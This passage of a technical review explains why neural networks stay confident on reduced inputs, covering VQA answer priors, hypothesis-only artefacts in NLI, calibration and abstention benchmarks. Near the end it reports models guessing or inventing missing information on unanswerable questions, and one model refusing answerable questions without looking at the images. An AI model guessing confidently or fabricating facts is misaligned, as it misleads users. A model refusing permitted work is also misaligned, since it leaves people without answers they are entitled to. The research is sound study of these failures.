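| Most frequent training answer for the opening words | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| Basic model with image | 51.61 | 19.73 |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.02 | 24.96 |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.62 | 27.47 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 |

Every model lost more than 23 points. The basic model with an image led the question-only model by less than four points, down from more than eight on VQA v2. The plate example helps explain these results. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues argue that models learn from question-answer pairs that white is a plausible colour for a plate, and then rely on this more than on the plate in the picture.

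These drops in accuracy are much larger than those on balanced pairs, but they probably overstate how far models rely on the prior in ordinary use. If every "What color is the" question with the answer "black" is in the test set, a model is never trained to give that answer to that kind of question. It may fail because it follows the prior, or because it cannot combine a question type and an answer that it learned separately. The training data also mislead the model about which answers are common in the test set, whereas learning the common answers normally does no harm.

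### What balancing left in place

VQA v2 remains skewed. Goyal and colleagues report that workers could not find a suitable second photograph for 22% of the original questions. Sometimes the object was too small to appear in similar photographs, and sometimes the alternative was too rare, like a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9% of the questions, the most common answer for the new photograph was the same as the original answer. Guo, Cheng and colleagues found that "2" still makes up 27% of the training answers to "how many" questions, compared with 31% in the original dataset by the same count.

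In *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) measured, without rearranging the training data, how such leftover skew affects models. They used GQA, a dataset of photographs with questions generated by a program from detailed annotations. Its creators had already evened out the answers, but some remain much more common than others. Kervadec and colleagues sorted the test questions into narrow groups, such as questions about objects on walls, and kept the groups with uneven answers. Within each group, they counted an answer as rare if it occurred no more than 1.2 times as often as the average answer. In a group with 60 red roses, 20 white, 10 yellow and 10 blue, the average is 25 and the cut-off is 30, so every answer except "red" is rare. They called this test GQA-OOD, for "out of distribution".

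Kervadec and colleagues found that a question-only model scored 34.8% when the correct answer was frequent and 24.0% when it was rare. LXMERT, the strongest model they tested, scored 57.7% and 49.8%. In relative terms, accuracy was 45% higher on frequent answers than on rare ones for the question-only model, and 16% higher for LXMERT. When the correct answer was rare, LXMERT gave a frequent one instead on 25% of the questions, and this rose to 42% for the very rarest answers.

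They also changed the skew in the training data directly. They trained one model on the balanced GQA questions and copies of it on ten equally large portions of the original, unbalanced questions. Overall accuracy was 60.7% with balanced training and averaged 59.8% with unbalanced training, but accuracy on the rarest answers was 24.6% and 18.3%. An overall score can easily hide this difference. Because the model and the amount of training were the same, the result is good evidence that skewed training answers cause the errors.

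Skewed answers alone may not be enough to make a model rely on the prior. Kervadec and colleagues trained another model that didn't have to recognise the objects in each photograph, because it received a list of them from the annotations. Its training answers were just as skewed, but it was almost as accurate on rare answers as on common ones. This fits the plate example, in which the model answers "white" for as long as it cannot recognise the colour. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of perfect vision, because the program that wrote the questions used the same annotations, and looking up an answer in a list is easier than recognising it in a photograph. Still, the result suggests that the prior has most influence when a model fails to recognise what is in the image.

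## The dataset explanation in NLI: labels given away by the hypothesis

In NLI, the counterpart of a question-only model is a hypothesis-only model, which never sees the premise. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, illustrates why such a model should fail. "Two children are swimming in the pool" follows from a premise about two boys swimming there, but contradicts a premise about two women. SNLI's three labels are almost evenly balanced, so a hypothesis-only model should get about a third of them right. In 2018, three groups independently found that such models got about two thirds right.

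### Classifiers that never see the premise

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier, on the hypotheses alone. The classifier represents a sentence as an unordered collection of words and neighbouring word pairs, so it captures almost no grammar. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label.

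On MultiNLI, the classifier scored 53.9% on genres in the training data and 52.3% on genres outside it, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most frequent label. Because the score barely drops on unfamiliar genres, the cues probably come more from how workers write than from particular topics.

Tsuchiya used an even simpler classifier, based only on single words, and still reached 63.3% on SNLI. Neural networks do not necessarily score much higher. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained network, which scored 61.6% with the hypothesis alone and 89.4% with both sentences. Much of what the hypothesis reveals about the label is therefore in its choice of words.

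Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), the third group, tested ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. They trained an LSTM-based network on the hypotheses of each. The table lists the datasets from largest to smallest, with accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Pairs | Hypothesis only | Most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers | 550,000 | 69.0 | 34.3 |
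| MultiNLI (familiar genres) | Crowd workers | 425,000 | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | Templates about the participants in an event | 150,000 | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | Automatic replacement of one word | 150,000 | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 30,000 | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers turned into statements | 25,000 | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
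| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | Adding or removing an adjective | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | Replacing a pronoun with a noun | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

(The MultiNLI figures are for the development set.)

The hypothesis-only model was more accurate than always guessing the most frequent label on six datasets. Its relative gains were largest on the two whose hypotheses came from crowd workers. Its accuracy was about double that baseline on SNLI and 57% higher on MultiNLI. On SPR, it was 32% higher. On SICK, MPE, ADD-1 and DPR, the model gave every example the most frequent label. Tsuchiya also found no gain on SICK. Both SICK and SNLI draw on photo captions, but he suggests SNLI has the bias because people wrote its hypotheses, whereas rules produced SICK's sentences.

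That may be right, but the four datasets without a gain are also the four smallest. SICK has 4,500 training pairs, compared with 549,367 in SNLI, so the classifiers may not have had enough examples to learn from. The baseline's failure on SICK also doesn't show that the dataset is free of artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues point to earlier work in which negation and the overlap between the two sentences were highly predictive of SICK's labels.

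Some of the gains also have little to do with annotators' habits. SPR includes hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient", which is true, and "The campaign was sentient", which is false. A model can label these correctly by knowing what experts and campaigns are, and Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias. In FN+, the cue seems to be bad grammar. Replacing a word in "That is the way the system works" can produce "That is the way the system creations", which the dataset labels as not entailed. Poliak and colleagues checked 100 FN+ hypotheses with each label by hand and judged 78% of the entailed ones grammatical, compared with 29% of the others.

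Fact verification, the task of deciding whether evidence supports a claim, has a related problem. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) cites work on the fact-verification dataset FEVER in which models given only the claim were competitive with models also given the evidence.

### How workers give the label away

A crowd worker who has to write three sentences for every caption will look for quick ways to do it. Gururangan and colleagues show the results with an SNLI caption about a woman on a loading dock who is talking to two men and selling bamboo sticks:

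- **Entailment:** "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The worker made the description vaguer by dropping the people's sex and replacing an exact number with a minimum.
- **Neutral:** "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." The worker added a purpose that is plausible but that the caption does not mention.
- **Contradiction:** "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The worker negated something that the caption implies.

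Each method produces characteristic words. Writers who generalise replace "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and "beach" with "outdoors". They add purposes, causes and adjectives such as "tall" or "sad" to neutral hypotheses, and use "nobody" and "no" in contradictions. Román Jaimes counted 1,784 uses of "nobody is" in SNLI's training hypotheses, all in contradictions.

Another easy way to contradict a caption is to say that its subject is sleeping. Most of the captions describe activities, and as Poliak and colleagues note, a sleeping person can't be doing them. "Is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times in the training hypotheses, and 86% of these are contradictions. "Cat" is also associated with contradiction, probably because the photographs include many dogs.

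The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. For the caption about two dogs running through a field, workers were given "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true sentence. It replaces "dogs" with a more general word, omits their number and contains two of the words most strongly associated with entailment in the finished dataset. The neutral example adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think these examples probably primed the workers. They infer this from the resemblance between the examples and the workers' sentences, and did not compare workers who had seen different examples. "Outdoors" is also a natural word for describing photographs like these, whatever examples the workers saw.

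### Measuring how strongly a word points to a label

To find the most revealing words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label, or class. PMI compares how often a word and a class occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ].

Suppose a dataset has 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 for each label. "Sleeping" occurs in 50 of them, of which 40 are contradictions. The probability that a hypothesis both contains "sleeping" and is a contradiction is 40/3,000, or 0.0133. If the word were unrelated to the label, this would be 50/3,000 × 1,000/3,000, or 0.0056. The observed probability is 2.4 times as high, so the PMI is the natural logarithm of 2.4, or 0.88. If only 4 of the 50 are entailments, the PMI of "sleeping" with entailment is −1.43. A PMI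 of zero means that the word is equally common in that class and the others.

With three equally common labels, the PMI cannot exceed the logarithm of 3, about 1.10. A word that occurs only once reaches this maximum by accident, because its single occurrence has to have some label. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before calculating. Counts of 1, 0 and 0 become 101, 100 and 100, and the PMI falls almost to zero. These are some of the words that then scored highest for each class:

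| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | outdoors, least, instrument, outside, animal | tall, first, sad, favorite | nobody, sleeping, no, tv, cat |
| MultiNLI | some, yes, something, sometimes, various | because, popular, many, most | never, no, nothing |

Most of these words are rare. "Outside" occurs in 8.0% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses, but none of the top five words for contradiction occurs in more than 3.2% of contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that workers used many different shortcuts.

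A classifier can still do well with rare or weak cues because it can combine them. Suppose a hypothesis contains three words, each twice as common in contradictions as in either of the other classes. One such word makes the probability of contradiction 0.5. If the words occur independently of each other within each class, all three make the odds 8 to 1 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.8.

Phrases can be more revealing than single words. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) looked for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed, that occur in at least 50 training examples. In SNLI, 96.4% of hypotheses containing "A human" are entailments, but 99.7% of those containing "tall human" are neutral. It looks as if the workers generalised a man or woman to a human and then added a detail that the caption did not support.

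Liu and colleagues also removed every training example containing a pattern that occurred with one label more than half the time, which left only 4.0% of SNLI's training set. That threshold is low, and with so many possible patterns, some will pass it by chance. But raising it to 80% still removed about a third of the examples.

A hypothesis's length also hints at its label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words or punctuation marks), whereas 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. About half of hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed. Adding a purpose makes a neutral hypothesis longer, and workers seem to have written many entailed ones by deleting words from the caption. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Length is a weaker clue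 in MultiNLI, perhaps because its genres are more varied.

### Easy and hard examples

If two-thirds of SNLI's labels can be guessed from the hypothesis, a model's overall score may be a poor measure of its ability to compare two sentences. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard examples, which it had labelled incorrectly. They then tested three models trained on both premises and hypotheses. The best, the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones.

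They inferred that these models rely heavily on artefacts, and that researchers had overestimated how well models recognise entailment. They wrote that the bulk of the models' success comes from the easy examples. Easy examples account for about 72% of DIIN's correct answers, but they also make up 67% of the test set, so their share would be only slightly lower if DIIN did equally well on easy and hard examples.

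The gap of almost 21 points is better evidence, though it has more than one possible cause. A hypothesis about somebody sleeping may be easy to label both without the premise and by comparing the two sentences properly. A model that used only the classifier's cues would get every hard example wrong, so DIIN must also have learned something else. Measuring how much models given both sentences depend on the artefacts requires other tests.

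Later models narrowed the gap. Liu and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, on the same hard examples, and it scored 82.7%, ten points higher than DIIN. Its lead on the whole test set was only about five points.

They also made a stricter split, in which an example is hard only if all its telltale patterns point to the wrong label. One hard hypothesis is "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat". The word "no" suggests contradiction and "his way" suggests neutral, but the premise describes a bare-chested man with his head and arm in a toilet seat, and the correct label is entailment. RoBERTa scored 98.9% on the easy part of this split and 75.8% on the hard part.

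Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting easy examples from the training data to remove artefacts can create new ones. Suppose 100 training hypotheses contain "no", of which 80 are contradictions, 12 neutral and 8 entailments. If researchers delete the 80 contradictions as too easy, "no" becomes a sure sign that a hypothesis is not a contradiction.

Deletion also removes examples of inferences that a model should learn, such as that a dog is an animal. Each example is correct by itself, but certain kinds of example appear too often with particular labels. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing the cues across labels instead of eliminating them. Other researchers keep the data and change the training so that models rely less on the cues, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

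### Hypotheses written by language models

Researchers now often use language models instead of crowd workers to write datasets. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested whether this avoids the artefacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, with a small addition about the output format, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on each new dataset and on the matching part of SNLI. This table gives the accuracy of the classifiers based on BERT, a pretrained transformer:

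| Training hypotheses | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (people) | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Labels were easier to predict from the hypotheses of all three models than from those written by people. The classifier trained on human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on other human ones. GPT-4's hypotheses therefore seem to share many of the patterns in the workers' hypotheses, but more consistently. Labelling errors don't explain the difference, since Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of GPT-4's pairs by hand and agreed with 94.3% of the labels, compared with 92.7% for SNLI.

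The models were also much more repetitive. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. In a fuller version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) restricted a simple classifier to the ten most informative words in each dataset. It still scored above 60% on each model-written dataset, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most frequent label.

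Part of the difference may come from how the hypotheses were collected. SNLI's many workers were advised not to reuse the same sentence, whereas each language model handled every caption separately, without access to the thousands of hypotheses about people swimming that it had already written.

The study also provides evidence on whether the instructions shaped the workers' habits. The instructions gave "The pets are sitting on a couch" as an example of a contradiction. Of the hypotheses that contain "couch", 81% are contradictions in SNLI and 91% are in Mistral's dataset. "Sitting" is also a strong sign of contradiction in Mistral's hypotheses. Language models are known to copy from examples in their prompts, so these results do not prove that people did the same, but they show that a single example can influence hypotheses throughout a dataset.

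More recent work tries to prevent artefacts while a model is generating the dataset. In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write an NLI benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures. In a pilot version, they found that words such as "might" and "perhaps" gave away the neutral label. They then banned hedging in neutral hypotheses, contradictions that only add "not", and differences of more than four words between the hypotheses for one premise. They also discarded or regenerated any pair that either of two classifiers labelled correctly. Only 2.07% of the pairs passed this filter in the first round.

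To check the result, Chomphooyod and colleagues gave two language models the finished hypotheses without the premises. The models scored between 21% and 29% on F1, a measure that combines the correctness and completeness of the answers for each label. With the premises, they scored between 76% and 88%. Random guessing would give about 33%, so the researchers conclude that the benchmark is robust against simple artefacts.

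This test is weaker than a normal hypothesis-only baseline because the two models had not trained on SEA-NLI's hypotheses, so they could not learn its particular cues. A score below 33% is also unsurprising for such a model, since answering "neutral" every time gives an F1 of only 17% if the labels are balanced.

Another of their checks did find a cue in hypothesis length. A rule that uses only length, labelling the longest hypotheses as entailments and the shortest as neutral, scored 39% on the benchmark's normal set and 54% on its hard set. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute the higher score to the large share of entailments in the hard set. The pattern is the reverse of SNLI's, where neutral hypotheses tend to be the longest, so a model that had learned SNLI's length pattern would have guessed wrong.

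## The overconfidence explanation: models never taught to be unsure

In the discussion of their work on input reduction, Feng and colleagues cite both the question-only and hypothesis-only results, yet they attribute their models' behaviour "primarily to the lack of accurate uncertainty estimates" in networks trained by maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to train a classifier, adjusts the model to make the correct answers in the training data as probable as possible. This amounts to lowering the average loss, as in the example of the white plates.

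Feng and colleagues set the dataset findings aside in two sentences. They note that SNLI's artefacts make it possible to train a model on the hypotheses alone, whereas they shortened the hypotheses only when testing a model that was already trained. They also note that a VQA model can learn surprisingly well without the images, whereas their own experiment shortened the question.

They do not spell out the argument, but it seems to rest on two differences between input reduction and partial-input baselines. They trained their models on complete examples, and input reduction removes words from the part of the input that the baselines keep. If a model relies mainly on the hypothesis, you might expect it to perform worse when most of the hypothesis is removed.

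However, a model that relies on artefacts needs only the words that carry them, so it could remain confident after every word in a hypothesis except "sleeping" is removed. Artefacts could therefore still cause the input reduction results, and the overconfidence explanation needs its own mechanism.

### How training raises confidence

The loss, −ln p, keeps falling as the probability p of the correct answer approaches 1, even when the model already gives that answer. If the first label is correct, the NLI model with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 has a confidence of 0.66 and a loss of 0.42. Doubling all three scores raises the confidence to 0.86 and lowers the loss to 0.15, and multiplying the original scores by five gives 0.99 and 0.007. Training can therefore lower the loss by scaling up the scores, without changing the answer or learning anything new about the sentences.

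In the plate example, the model's confidence in "white" stopped at 0.7 because it could not tell the plates apart. A large network can often learn to tell all its training examples apart, and then nothing in the training data prevents its confidence from approaching 1 on every one. It still makes mistakes on new examples, so its confidence on them exceeds its accuracy.

In their study of calibration, Guo and colleagues observed this pattern in image classifiers. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the expected calibration error was 4.9% for an old five-layer network and 16.5% for a modern 110-layer one. Late in the larger network's training, its loss on test images rose while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality, but they think large networks become more accurate in their classifications while their probabilities become less accurate.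 Two LSTM-based classifiers of film reviews were also miscalibrated, with errors of about 6.6%.

These figures describe ordinary test inputs. They matter less for fragments than the fact that the loss depends only on the training examples, all of which have an answer. SNLI contains no hypothesis labelled "too short to judge", and VQA contains no question for which the correct response is to ask what the person means. Two networks could have the same training loss even if one spreads its probability evenly when asked "flower?" and the other puts 0.9 on "yellow". Feng and colleagues say their reading comprehension model stayed confident after the word "Broncos" was removed because nobody had trained it to lower its confidence on such inputs.

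### Confidence in noise

A lack of training on fragments would explain why a model's confidence in them is unreliable, but not why it is high. To explain the high confidence, Feng and colleagues cite research on images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They counted an error whenever the network gave any digit a probability above 0.5. It did so for 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%.

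They also replaced the softmax with ten separate yes-or-no outputs, so that the network could reject every digit. The error rate fell to 68%, but the average confidence on errors was still 87.9%. Having to choose a digit accounts for some of the false recognitions, but most of them remain when the network can reject all ten.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that networks label confidently but that look nothing like the labelled object. They made random changes to random images and kept each change that raised a network's confidence in some class. Within 50 rounds, this produced images that look nothing like digits but that a digit classifier labelled with at least 99.99% confidence. For a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object, patterned images reached a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 rounds. Images built pixel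 by pixel reached a median of only 22% after 20,000 rounds, although the search still found images above 99% for 45 classes.

Nguyen and colleagues' main hypothesis is that a classifier learns how probable each label is for a given input, but not how probable the input itself is. It divides the space of possible images among its classes, and the region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the part containing real photographs of starfish. An image deep inside that region gets a confident label even if nothing like it occurs in the world. A model that also learned which inputs are likely could be less confident about improbable ones.

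Their search resembles input reduction, since both procedures look for inputs that keep a model confident. Many of the patterned images contain something typical of their class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, which people often recognise once they know the label. These classifications are therefore overconfident but not arbitrary, and the same could be true for text.

### Why confidence can grow with distance from the data

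Goodfellow and colleagues think rubbish examples exist because networks behave almost linearly. If a score changes at a steady rate as the input moves in some direction, it becomes extreme once the input has moved far enough. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a version of this idea for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For almost any input x, multiplying x by a large enough number α brings the network's confidence in some class as close to 1 as you like.

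The proof has four steps:

1. For a fixed pattern of units that are on (passing their number through) and off (giving zero), the network is just a linear formula. There are finitely many patterns, so they divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions, with one formula in each.
2. As α grows, the input αx moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since the number of regions is finite, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
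3. In that last region, each class's score is a constant plus α times a fixed slope. Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope, the leading score pulls away from the others at a steady rate.
4. As the gaps between the scores grow without limit, the leading probability approaches 1.

Suppose the scores in the last region are 0.3α, 0.2α + 0.5 and 0.1α. The confidence is 0.57 when α is 10, 0.99 when α is 50, and 0.9999 when α is 100.

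Hein and colleagues checked this by scaling up images of random noise. Their digit classifier typically reached 99.9% confidence when the noise was multiplied by 1.5, and their three classifiers of colour images needed factors between 8 and 28. Scaling usually pushes pixel values beyond the permitted range, so the results are not valid images. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to ordinary images, because their pixel values must stay within that range.

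It applies even less directly to input reduction. The models in the 2018 study read text with LSTMs, which keep their running summary within a fixed range, so it cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Feng and colleagues also note that their fragments, such as "flower?", differ only slightly from valid examples, so they are not far from the training data as noise images are. The linear account has weaker support for small changes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* applies it to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a normal image and its adversarial copy usually lie in different linear regions, which contradicts the account's assumption. The research on images shows that networks can be very confident about meaningless inputs, but it does not establish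 why they are confident about a question with four words missing.

The same research suggests that maximum likelihood is only part of the cause. Hein and colleagues proved an opposite result for radial basis function networks, which train on the same loss. Far from the training examples, these networks' scores fade to zero, so they give every class nearly the same probability. The loss therefore does not fully determine how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs, which depends partly on the network's design. Goodfellow and colleagues found that radial basis function networks generalise poorly, which is one reason researchers rarely use them.

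### Why turning down all the confidences does not help

Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, a simple remedy for overconfidence on ordinary inputs. After training, researchers divide all of a model's scores by one number, the temperature T, before applying the softmax. They choose the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out examples. With T = 2, the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become 1.0, 0.5 and 0.05, and the confidence drops from 0.66 to 0.50. The scores stay in the same order, so the model's answers don't change. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

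But T is the same for every input. The VQA model's confidence in "yellow" was 0.827 for the full question and 0.819 for "flower?". If we assume for simplicity that the rest of the probability was on a single other answer in both cases, T = 2 lowers these figures to 0.69 and 0.68. The model is now less confident about the fragment, but also about the full question, which it understood, and the two are as hard to tell apart as before. In Hein and colleagues' theorem, a higher temperature only means that the input has to move further out before the confidence approaches 1.

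Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, tested temperature scaling on leave-one-out heatmaps for film reviews. The heatmaps changed little, and leave-one-out was no better at picking out the words that matter. To distinguish fragments from full questions, a model needs a measure of uncertainty that responds to the particular input.

### The test on earlier checkpoints

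Guo and colleagues' account suggests testing the first part of the mechanism on a model from early in training. If models become overconfident mainly late in training, when they can lower their loss only by growing more confident in answers they already get right, then the early model's confidence should fall as the question loses words, and input reduction should stop sooner.

Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on copies of their SQuAD model saved after each epoch (a full pass through the training data) and report that earlier copies gave similar results. So the behaviour can occur without late overfitting, and stopping training sooner would not prevent it. They conclude that models need new training objectives that account for uncertainty.

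The test covers one model on one dataset, and Feng and colleagues give no figures for it. "Similar results" could refer to the length of the fragments, the model's confidence in them, or both. A fragment can be short without the model being confident, because input reduction requires no minimum confidence. Even the earliest copy of the model had been trained on every question once, which is enough to learn a great deal.

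The result also fits the dataset explanation. In the plate example, the model learns the most common answer before it can use the photograph. A model that relies on such shortcuts should need very little of its input early in training. The checkpoint test rules out one cause of overconfidence, but it does not support the overconfidence explanation over priors and artefacts.

### Where the predictions differ

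Other experiments could separate the two explanations. Suppose that 80% of the training hypotheses containing "sleeping" are contradictions. A model that has learned only this association should answer "contradiction" to the fragment "sleeping" with a confidence of about 0.8. If its confidence is 0.97, the association does not explain the excess, but overconfidence could. The difference should be clearest for words that occur equally often with all three labels. The dataset explanation predicts a confidence of about a third for these words, whereas an overconfident model could give one label a confidence near 1.

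The explanations also imply different results when researchers change only the data or only the training objective. If overconfidence is the main cause, models should stay confident about fragments even after researchers balance the data, but become less confident when they change only the objective. If priors and artefacts are the main cause, balancing the data should affect confidence more than changing the objective does.

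Overconfidence alone explains little about which answer a model will choose. Feng and colleagues took 50 reduced SNLI examples from each class and gave them to a second network with a different design. It chose the same label as the first network for 81.3% of them. If the second network's answers were unrelated to the reduced examples, the two would have agreed on about a third. Both networks must have learned something similar about these words from SNLI. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly suggest that different image classifiers often make the same mistakes because they all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data. On that account, overconfidence may explain how high the probability is, but the training data determine which label gets it.

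### Models that could say "I don't know"

Unlike the models in the 2018 study, current language models write their own responses, so they could reply to "flower?" by asking what the person wants to know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models often guess instead because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing scores better on average whenever the chance is above zero, so a model that always answers will outscore an otherwise identical one that sometimes abstains. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. VQA's scoring also rewards guessing,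 since "yellow" can earn full marks and a request for clarification earns nothing.

They propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, the deduction is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should abstain, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

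Kalai and colleagues place the problem at a different stage of training from Feng and colleagues. Kalai and colleagues note that language models are often well calibrated after the first stage, when they learn by maximum likelihood from large amounts of text. Calibration tends to get worse later, when developers train models to give responses that score well. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate responses often prefer confident ones, which adds to the incentive to guess.

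*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer more than 35,000 unanswerable questions drawn from 20 datasets. One asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues created some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question. This resembles input reduction, but input reduction removes the words that matter least to the model, while they removed the information a person would need most.

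Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which did very well on some datasets and almost never abstained on others. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. They also compared two models given extra training in step-by-step reasoning with the models they were built from. The extra training raised accuracy on reasoning problems but reduced abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often made up the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after working that included doubts.

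Because each pair of models shares the same original training, this comparison is good evidence that later training can make a model less willing to abstain. It supports the overconfidence explanation's claim that what training rewards matters. However, the reasoning problems used in such training normally have solutions, and "every question has an answer" is also a pattern in the data, so this explanation overlaps with the one based on dataset artefacts. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect something similar in another family of models, which became worse at noticing missing context after training on example responses, perhaps because few of the examples had missing context.

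Models may also fail to abstain for reasons other than poor uncertainty estimates. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to indicate this in their answers. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that doubt about an answer and the unanswerability of a question are separate signals, so no single confidence threshold can capture both. Given a reduced input, a model could correctly predict that "yellow" is the dataset's answer and still fail to detect that "flower?" doesn't ask for a colour.

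*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models that could control robots decline instructions that don't fit an image. On 6,069 pairs of images and instructions, abstention rates ranged from 9.2% for Qwen 3.5 27B to 39.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models mostly abstained when the object in the instruction was missing, and seldom when the instruction could refer to several objects, a case closer to the ambiguity of "flower?". Within the GPT 5.4 family, model size had little effect on abstention, and more reasoning reduced it.

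Newer models do much better in *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark of questions about satellite images. Each model made three attempts at 12 questions that the available evidence cannot settle. Ten models each abstained in at least 30 of the 36 attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only 5. Twelve questions is a small sample, but the gap between models is too large to be due to chance, and it shows that neural networks do not inevitably guess with confidence.

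Some of the models that abstained most reliably on unanswerable questions also abstained when they should have answered. GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 attempts at the unanswerable questions, but also in 38.8% of its attempts at answerable recognition questions, usually without opening an image. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol were more selective, each abstaining in 35 of the 36 attempts at the unanswerable questions and in fewer than 5% of attempts at the recognition questions.

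## The third explanation: fragments that look meaningless but predict the answer

In the third explanation, a fragment that looks meaningless to people may still be good evidence for the answer. Longpre and colleagues, who worked on question answering, think fragments may contain information that is useful well beyond the dataset they came from. However, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, conclude that the information in their image fragments is real but may hold only within the benchmark.

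### Fragments from one dataset, models from another

Longpre and colleagues tested three possible causes of the input reduction results: poor calibration, dataset bias, and a lack of pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of general text before it learns a task. They trained BERT and XLNet, two pretrained transformers, on six question answering datasets in which every answer is a stretch of the accompanying passage. They then reduced 2,000 questions from each dataset. For comparison, they made random fragments of the same lengths, as Feng and colleagues had done. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

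| Dataset | Source of the questions | Full question | Reduced, BERT | Reduced, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Crowd workers | 11.54 | 2.32 | 2.65 |
| HotpotQA | Crowd workers | 18.96 | 2.07 | 2.55 |
| NewsQA | Crowd workers | 7.59 | 2.08 | 1.80 |
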